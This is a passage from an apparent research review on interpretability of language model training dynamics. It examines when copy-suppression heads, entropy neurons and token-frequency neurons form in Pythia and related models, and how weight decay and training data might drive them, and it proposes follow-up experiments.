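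The new model's loss differed from the official model's by 0.29 at step 1,000, but the two stayed within 0.06 of each other from step 2,000 onwards. The early difference between the runs may be related to the later dip.

To compare copying and suppression in this run, Dahiya and Blondin applied the same intervention to the 12 copying heads from before and to 15 suppressing heads selected at the end of the run. At each checkpoint they tested, they replaced the full output of one set with its output on a prompt that had a different name at the first mention. The heads had been helping if this made the prediction worse and harmful if it made the prediction better.

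The copying heads were already clearly harmful at step 1,800, the earliest checkpoint in this comparison. The suppressing heads were first clearly helpful at step 6,000. These steps are about 8 billion tokens apart, but copying could have begun before step 1,800, and suppression could have begun before its effect was large enough to distinguish from zero.

The way they selected the heads also biases the result towards this order. They chose the copying heads when accuracy was lowest and the suppressing heads at the end of training, so each set was likely to have a strong effect around the time they chose it. Other heads may have done some suppression earlier, but too weakly to keep the model from preferring the repeated name.

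### Other models and tasks

Dahiya and Blondin found a similar order in two of the Stanford GPT-2 runs. They replaced the output of the first MLP layer with its output on a matching prompt in which no name was repeated. At step 1,500, this raised the correct name's lead by 1.12 logits in one run and 1.47 in the other. Replacing the head that later became the main suppressor changed the lead by about 0.002. By the end of training, replacing the MLP layer's output reduced the lead by more than 4 logits, and replacing the suppressing head reduced it by 1.93 and 1.51.

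In GPT-2, too, information about repetition was therefore harmful before the later suppressing head became important. But Dahiya and Blondin didn't repeat the copying-head tests there, so the early harm may not have come from copying heads. The head with the largest suppressing effect at the end of training also differed between the two runs.

The result for OLMo-1B is weaker. At its early checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens, the model's accuracy was 0.437 and its average lead was −0.22. Replacing the residual stream at the second mention raised the lead by only 0.045, so the model still favored the wrong name. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered the lead by 5.14. The information at the second mention therefore went from harmful to helpful in OLMo-1B as well, but the early harm was small. Dahiya and Blondin didn't trace a suppressing head in this model.

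They also used a different task to test whether information that hurts a model early in training could help it later. In the Greater-Than task, a model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17" and should choose an ending above 23. The score is the probability given to valid endings minus the probability given to invalid ones. At step 1,000, replacing the residual stream at the "23" with one from a prompt that had another starting year raised the score by 0.08 in the 160M model, 0.10 in the 410M model and 0.32 in the 1B model. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered the score by 0.67 to 0.74.

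This result doesn't show that suppression develops late, because Dahiya and Blondin didn't identify a suppressing head for the task. The reversal doesn't depend on a dip in performance, because the 410M model had an accuracy of 0.553 at step 1,000, when the 160M and 1B models were below chance.

A factual recall task gives more relevant evidence. The prompt states the capitals of two countries and then asks for the first one again, so the second capital competes with the correct answer. Accuracy fell from 0.567 at step 512 to 0.083 at step 3,000, then rose to 0.917 by the end of training. A head that lowers the competing answer in the finished model had almost no effect at steps 2,000 and 3,000. At the end of training, replacing it reduced the correct answer's lead of 1.97 by 1.33. The late development of suppression therefore isn't limited to names, although Dahiya and Blondin didn't test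 whether copying heads caused the temporary drop in accuracy.

Other tasks don't necessarily follow the same pattern. In subject-verb agreement, a model has to choose a verb that agrees with the subject and ignore another noun between them. Replacing the residual stream at that noun had a small positive effect, about 0.02, both early in training and at the end, with no reversal.

Dahiya and Blondin leave open the question of why copying developed first in Pythia. They suggest investigating it by changing the training data, or by intervening during training to alter how copying develops, and then measuring the effect on suppression.

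## What could drive these components to form

Dahiya and Blondin offer two possible reasons why copying came first in Pythia. Suppression may become useful only once the model can make the repeated name a candidate, or the order may come from the training data. The loss function, the optimiser and the architecture could also matter. All of these explanations apply to entropy neurons and token-frequency neurons as well, and more than one may be right, since a component might need several of these factors to form. But they lead to different predictions, a few of which researchers have tested by changing how models are trained.

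### The cost of confident mistakes

Suppose induction heads promote a token that turns out to be right 90 percent of the time. If the model gives this token a probability q, its average loss is:

loss(q) = −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q)

This treats all other tokens as a single alternative. Dividing the remaining probability among them in fixed proportions adds the same amount at every q.

With q = 0.99, the loss is 0.470 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and 98 percent of that comes from the 10 percent of cases where the copy is wrong. With q = 0.90, the loss is 0.325, the lowest possible value. Even a very underconfident prediction, with q = 0.70, gives a loss of only 0.441, which is lower than the loss at 0.99.

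An entropy neuron could lower the probability from 0.99 to 0.90 by multiplying the logits by 0.48. Its output would need to be about 1.8 times as long as the rest of the residual stream, by the formula given earlier. A copy-suppression head could do the same by lowering the copied token's logit by 2.4. But training could also weaken the copying heads instead of forming a regulator.

A separate regulator helps only if the copy's reliability varies in a way that the copying heads don't already take into account. Suppose the 90 percent is an average over two equally common contexts, in which the copy is right 99 percent and 81 percent of the time. A fixed probability of 0.90 gives an average loss of 0.325, while matching the probability to each context gives 0.271. Lowering the fixed probability from 0.99 to 0.90 therefore achieves nearly three-quarters of the possible reduction in loss without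 a regulator.

Under this account, regulators should form where the model can use context to identify predictions that are less reliable than usual. The entropy neuron that Stolfo and colleagues studied most closely fits this prediction, because it raises the loss slightly when GPT-2 Small is right and lowers it a lot when the model is confidently wrong. But the neuron could have first formed for some other reason.

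This pressure depends on how far the model's confidence exceeds its accuracy, so a fall in entropy isn't enough to show that it increases during training. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* found that the next-token entropy of OLMo 1B fell consistently throughout pretraining. A mistake adds more to the loss when the model is more confident, at least 4.6 nats if the wrong token had a probability of 0.99, compared with 2.3 if it had 0.90. But the model also makes fewer mistakes as it improves.

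A short calculation gives a better measure. If we multiply all the logits by a factor β, the average loss at β = 1 changes at the rate:

d(loss)/dβ = mean loss − mean entropy

When this difference is positive, shrinking all the logits slightly would lower the loss. In the example with q = 0.99, the entropy is 0.056 and the difference is 0.414, so there is strong pressure to lower confidence. At q = 0.90, the difference is zero.

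In the Pythia and OLMo 2 models mentioned at the start, mean entropy equals mean loss at the end of pretraining, so no uniform rescaling would improve them. The fall in OLMo's entropy is therefore poor evidence of growing pressure for regulation in general. Pressure could still exist in particular kinds of text, or existing regulators could be hiding it by already correcting the model's confidence. To find out, a study would have to measure loss minus entropy at each checkpoint, separately for repeated and unrepeated text, with the candidate regulators intact and with them ablated.

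The OLMo study also found that MLP activity became concentrated on fewer neurons during pretraining, and that the change was largest in the last layer. Entropy neurons and token-frequency neurons are in that layer, but the measurement is a total over thousands of neurons, so it can't show whether these neurons were among those that became more active.

### Something to correct

A regulator can reduce the loss only if the rest of the model makes predictions that need correcting. For copy suppression, this follows from the gradient given earlier, which pushes a wrong token's logit down in proportion to its probability. At step 2,000, Pythia 160M gave the repeated name in the naming task a probability of 0.024. If copying heads raised that to 0.5, the gradient would push the name's logit down about 20 times as strongly.

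Suppression heads should therefore form after copying heads, which matches the order found in the naming task. By the same reasoning, token-frequency neurons should form after the n-gram predictors that move the model away from the unigram distribution, and entropy neurons should form after whatever first makes the model overconfident in some contexts.

Models repeat themselves long before suppression heads form. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers on algorithmic tasks, such as adding each pair of neighbouring numbers in a list. Within about 50 training steps, roughly 80 percent of output tokens matched the token that followed. The hidden states at different positions had become almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, so the model produced nearly the same logits at every position. The repetition and the similarity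 between hidden states both faded as the model learned where to attend.

In a second task, neighbouring outputs in the training data were never equal. The model didn't start repeating tokens back to back, but early in training its outputs still consisted of only a few different tokens, so this lack of variety doesn't require repetition in the training data.

Gopalani and Hu found the same pattern in language models. They had Pythia models with 14M to 2.8B parameters generate eight tokens in response to each of 100 science questions. The average similarity of the hidden states was 0.4 to 0.65 at initialisation and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many outputs were a single repeated token, such as a line break. In OLMo 2 7B, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150, the first public checkpoint, and dropped to about 0.43 by step 600.

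Suppressing this repetition would do little to lower the pretraining loss, even though copy suppression seems suited to the problem. The repetition appears when the model generates its own text, especially when it always picks the most likely token. During pretraining, the model predicts real text, where assigning a common token a probability equal to its usual frequency at every position isn't overconfident.

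Better use of context was enough to end the repetition in Gopalani and Hu's small model, whose only attention head could hardly have been a specialised suppressor. When they multiplied the model's attention to the relevant positions by 10 from the start of training, the similarity peaked at about 0.6 instead of 0.95, and the model learned the task sooner. Multiplying the attention by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged the repetition.

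So the early repetition neither supports nor refutes the idea that suppression follows copying, but it shows that "copying" needs a careful definition. A study that measured only how often a model repeats tokens would place the need for suppression in the first few steps, thousands of steps too early.

The observed order doesn't establish that suppression depends on copying. Suppression may come later simply because it takes longer to learn, since the head must combine what the model is about to predict with what appeared earlier. When Dahiya and Blondin moved a mature suppression head into an early model, it worked quite well, so a lack of usable inputs can't fully explain the delay. Weak pressure and slow learning both remain possible explanations.

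### Copy suppression in models that sort lists

The clearest evidence that data can determine whether copy suppression forms comes from list sorting, a much simpler task than language modeling. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer transformer with no MLPs and usually two attention heads to sort lists of ten different numbers from 0 to 50. To do this, a head attends to the smallest number in the list that is larger than the current one, and copies it.

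Both heads first learned to copy overlapping ranges of numbers. After that, the model ended up in one of three main states:

- **Vocabulary-splitting:** each head copies different ranges of numbers.
- **Copy-suppression:** one head copies every number, while the other attends to the same numbers and lowers their logits.
- **One-head sorting:** one head does the work and the other is almost switched off.

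The outcome depended on the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists. Urdshals and Urdshals changed the gaps in several ways, including discarding lists with large gaps, allowing only gaps within a certain range, and making the lists longer.

| Training lists | Mean gap | Variance of gaps | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten random numbers | 4.7 | 14.7 | Vocabulary-splitting |
| Many large-gap lists removed | 2.7 | 3.9 | Vocabulary-splitting |
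| More removed | 2.2 to 2.4 | 2.2 to 2.7 | Copy-suppression |
| Still more removed | 2.0 | 1.6 | One-head sorting |
| Gaps from 2 to at least 21 | 5.2 | 10.8 to 11.0 | Vocabulary-splitting |
| Gaps from 2 to between 12 and 19 | 5.1 to 5.2 | 7.6 to 10.5 | Copy-suppression |
| Gaps from 2 to 11 | 5.1 | 6.8 | One-head sorting |
| 22 random numbers | 2.3 | 2.6 | Vocabulary-splitting |
| 23 random numbers | 2.2 | 2.3 | One-head sorting |

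Among lists with a similar mean gap, copy suppression appeared at intermediate variance. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that both heads are useful on varied lists, that one is enough on very uniform lists, and that in between, the second head is nearly unnecessary but can still make small adjustments to the first. Models with three or four heads support this explanation, because they developed a copy-suppressing head even on the default lists, where the heads in two-head models had split the numbers between them.

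Variance can't be the whole explanation, though. With longer lists, the models went straight from vocabulary-splitting to one-head sorting, with no copy suppression in the tested range. Earlier training also mattered. A vocabulary-splitting model switched to copy suppression when trained further on the lists with a mean gap of 2.2, but a copy-suppressing model didn't switch back when trained on the default lists. If language models behave similarly, a suppression head could outlast the conditions that produced it, and the text a model sees late in training might be little help in explaining why the head exists.

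Ablating the head left the sorting model's accuracy unchanged but slightly raised its loss and entropy, so the head had been making the model more confident. McDougall and colleagues found the opposite effect in GPT-2 Small. Urdshals and Urdshals point out that the sorting model was always right, so extra confidence could only help. This fits the general account of the loss, under which a regulator should raise confidence when it is below accuracy and lower it when it is above.

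This model is very different from Pythia. In GPT-2 Small, the suppression head comes after the copying heads and can respond to what they predict. In a one-layer model, the two heads run in parallel, so neither receives the other's output. Language data also has no obvious equivalent of the gap between sorted numbers. The experiment does support a more general hypothesis, that suppression develops in heads that otherwise contribute little, which could be tested by training language models that differ only in the number of heads.

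### Weight decay and long output vectors

Stolfo and colleagues use weight decay to argue that entropy neurons must be useful. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a neuron could keep an unusually long output vector only if training kept supporting it. The strength of this argument depends on how fast the weights shrink.

In AdamW, a common optimiser, each step changes a weight w as follows:

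new w = w − ηλw − η · (gradient-based update)

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. If the gradient-based updates average zero, only the decay term remains, and it multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ at each step. After t steps about exp(−ηλt) of the weight is left, so its half-life is:

half-life = ln 2 / (ηλ)

Biderman and colleagues give the peak learning rates for Pythia. Each model's learning rate falls from its peak along a cosine curve, reaching 10 percent of it by step 143,000, and averages about 55 percent of the peak. Pythia's weight decay appears to be 0.01. The table also shows the result for 0.1, another common setting.

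| Pythia model | Peak learning rate | Half-life at peak rate, λ = 0.01 | Left at end of training, λ = 0.01 | Left at end of training, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.001 | 69,000 steps | 46% | 0.04% |
| 160M | 0.0006 | 116,000 steps | 62% | 0.9% |
| 410M and 1B | 0.0003 | 231,000 steps | 79% | 9% |
| 1.4B | 0.0002 | 347,000 steps | 85% | 21% |
| 2.8B | 0.00016 | 433,000 steps | 88% | 28% |
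| 6.9B and 12B | 0.00012 | 578,000 steps | 91% | 39% |

With a weight decay of 0.01, the argument fails for Pythia 410M and 1B, the two Pythia models in which Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons. If an output vector grew long early in training and nothing then counteracted the decay, it would still have at least 79 percent of its length at the end. With a weight decay of 0.1, it could have as little as 9 percent, and the argument would be reasonable.

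These figures assume AdamW's form of weight decay. Biderman and colleagues list the optimiser only as Adam, which can also apply decay by adding it to the gradient before rescaling. The half-life formula doesn't cover that case. The argument may also hold for the other models with entropy neurons, such as GPT-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but each needs its own calculation.

The argument works much better in some other training runs. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) describes two AdamW runs in which the learning rate times the decay was 0.0004, which gives a half-life of only about 1,700 steps. But there is another problem with judging usefulness by length, because these runs had almost the same loss even though the query and key weights in one layer were about twice as large in the run with the higher learning rate. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning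 Rate Transfer* (2025) also reports that higher learning rates combined with lower decay generally produce larger weights.

Those comparisons are between runs. Neurons in the same layer share one learning rate and one decay, so these settings alone don't explain why one neuron is much longer than its neighbours. Its length suggests that training made it grow at some point, but when the half-life is long, length doesn't show whether the neuron is still useful or when it grew. Ablation is much better evidence of usefulness, and comparing checkpoints is the only way to find out when the neuron grew.

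In one 124M-parameter Llama-style model, weight decay seems to have affected the loss mainly by changing the size of the training steps relative to the weights, rather than by clearing away useless weights. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared a run with a decay of 0.1 to one with none. The weights grew faster without decay. When the researchers raised the learning rate of that run to keep its steps in proportion to its weights, the two loss curves stayed close together.

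The half-life also suggests that weight decay alone wouldn't create the effective null space that entropy neurons need. In Pythia 410M with a decay of 0.01, a direction of the unembedding matrix that the model doesn't use would keep 79 percent of its initial strength. For that direction to become part of the null space, either the gradient must shrink it further, or other directions must grow many times stronger so that it is weak by comparison.

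Urdshals and Urdshals also suggest that weight decay pushes down the weights of the less useful head until that head switches to copy suppression. They used a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.005. If they used AdamW's form of decay, it would take about 139,000 steps to halve a weight that training wasn't otherwise maintaining. But one head in the three-head model had switched to copy suppression by around step 5,900, when decay alone would have shrunk such a weight by only 3 percent. The explanation is more plausible if they used the older form of decay, which can act much faster. They trained models without decay only on the default lists, so it isn't known whether the two-head model would still develop copy suppression without it.

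The architecture mainly limits which confidence-regulating components are possible. Entropy neurons need a final normalisation layer, and copy suppression needs an available attention head. These requirements don't explain when the components form, because Pythia has its normalisation and all its heads from step 0.

### Training without a reward for copying

The most relevant intervention so far is Hapax, a training method that removes the reward for correct copying. Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, used it to test whether models need induction heads to learn other ways of using context. They trained two models with 1B parameters on the Pile, using Pythia's design and settings. One was an ordinary model for comparison. For the other, they left a token out of the loss whenever the same pair of tokens had already appeared in the passage:

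omit token j if (xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) = (xⱼ₋₁, xⱼ) for some earlier i

In "The dog barked. The dog slept", the second "dog" doesn't count towards the loss, because "The dog" has appeared before. The word stays in the input, so the model can still use it to predict later ones. The rule excluded 31.7 percent of the 41.7 billion tokens over 19,900 steps. A stricter version, which also excluded close matches such as the same word with and without a leading space, excluded 52.5 percent.

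The method greatly weakened copying. On repeated sequences of random tokens, the Hapax model's accuracy was 66 percent lower than the ordinary model's, and the stricter version's was 89 percent lower. In the ordinary model, prefix-matching scores rose suddenly, and 12 of the 128 heads reached a score above 0.8. Scores in the Hapax model rose gradually over about 1,800 steps, and only one head reached a score above 0.8.

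Sahin and colleagues tested the Hapax model on tasks where it had to infer a rule from examples, such as naming the capital of a country. When the examples never contained the answer, the model did better on 26 of the 28 tasks that showed a statistically significant difference. The model was not generally damaged, so if it turned out to lack some regulator, a general failure to learn would be an unlikely reason.

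Six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the Hapax model lowered the logit of the token that an induction head would have promoted, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model. A kind of copy suppression therefore developed even though copying was weak, which seems to be evidence against the idea that suppression needs strong copying heads first.

That conclusion needs some care, because Hapax both removes the reward for copying and makes copying harmful. It excludes the cases where copying succeeds from the loss but keeps those where it fails. In the example, "slept" still counts towards the loss, so a model that copied "barked" there would be penalized in full. An earlier version of the paper, *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025), found that the model's accuracy at continuing repeated natural text fell as training went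 on, as one would expect if it was learning to avoid repetition.

The six heads may also not be copy-suppression heads in the usual sense. Sahin and colleagues selected them because they attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, but this doesn't show that they respond to the model's predictions. The test suggested earlier for head L8H9 in Pythia 160M could show whether they do.

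Sahin and colleagues set out to study in-context learning, and their results don't cover entropy neurons or general copy-suppression scores. Measuring these in the models they trained would be a cheap next step, and the candidate causes predict different results:

- If suppression heads need strong copying heads, the Hapax model should have few of them, or they should form late.
- If any unwarranted prediction of a repeated token is enough, they should form anyway, perhaps earlier than in the ordinary model, because every repeated pair that would have rewarded copying is missing from the loss.
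- If entropy neurons develop mainly to restrain copying, the Hapax model should lack them. If they respond to overconfidence of all kinds, they should be present but react much less to repeated text.

Şahin and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, which gives 29 checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 3,800, where Pythia has three. Researchers could therefore also use the ordinary model to test whether copying or suppression comes first. The main limitation is that the runs cover only 14 percent of Pythia's 143,000 steps. If entropy neurons form after that point, neither model will have them, so a researcher should check whether the ordinary model has them before drawing any conclusion from their absence in the other.

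### Experiments that could separate the causes

| Change to training | Status | What remains to be measured or done |
|---|---|---|
| Leave correct copies out of the loss | Run by Sahin and colleagues | Entropy neurons and copy-suppression scores |
| Change how often and how reliably text repeats | Run by Aoyama and colleagues, for induction heads | The same for suppression heads and entropy neurons |
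| Change the gaps in lists to be sorted | Run by Urdshals and Urdshals | The thresholds with different weight decay |
| Strengthen or weaken attention during training | Run by Gopalani and Hu, on small algorithmic models | A version for copying heads in a language model |
| Vary reliability between contexts but keep its average fixed | Proposed here | Everything |
| Block copying heads until a chosen step | Proposed here, following a suggestion by Dahiya and Blondin | Everything |
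| Change weight decay partway through training | Proposed here | Everything |

A researcher could test the account based on confident mistakes by generating two sets of training text in which repeated tokens are equally common and copying is right 90 percent of the time on average. In the first set, copying would be 90 percent reliable in every passage. In the second, it would be 99 percent reliable in half the passages and 81 percent in the rest, with a marker early in each passage showing which kind it was. Copying heads should form in both cases. If regulators form because they match confidence to context, they should be much stronger with the second set, where they could reduce the loss by up to 0.054 nats per copied token. Failing to find them there would not rule out the account, since the copying heads might learn to use the marker directly.

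Blocking copying during training would test whether suppression depends on it. One could force heads with a high prefix-matching score to attend only to the first token until, say, step 5,000, and then release them. If suppression depends on copying, it should be delayed by about as much as copying is. If it merely takes longer to learn than copying, it should appear at its usual time. The researcher would have to check often for new copying heads, because other heads could start copying if only a fixed list were blocked. A control run should block the same number of unrelated heads, since losing any heads could slow the model's learning.

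The same approach could show whether entropy neurons depend on induction heads. In the blocked run, the neurons might form at the usual time and lower confidence on ordinary text, but respond to repetition only after the block is lifted. That would mean induction heads supply one of the neurons' inputs but don't cause them to form.

The simplest way to test the role of weight decay is to take a checkpoint of Pythia 410M in which the weight vectors of candidate entropy neurons have already grown long, and continue training from it in separate runs with a decay of 0, 0.01 and 0.1. In the run with 0.1, a vector that the gradient did not maintain would halve in length in about 23,000 steps at the peak learning rate, and more slowly once the rate had fallen. If a neuron's vector stayed long relative to others in its layer, this would indicate that the gradient was still maintaining it. The learning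 rate should be adjusted in each run to keep the size of updates in proportion to the weights, so that the runs differ only in decay.

Doing this with a very small model would take less compute but could easily miss the effect. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) trained models with Pythia 70M's architecture for 20,000 steps, with a peak learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.01. Over that run, a weight that the gradient did not maintain would keep about 90 percent of its size. With a weight decay of 0.1, it would keep about a third, which should be enough to tell a useful neuron from a leftover one.
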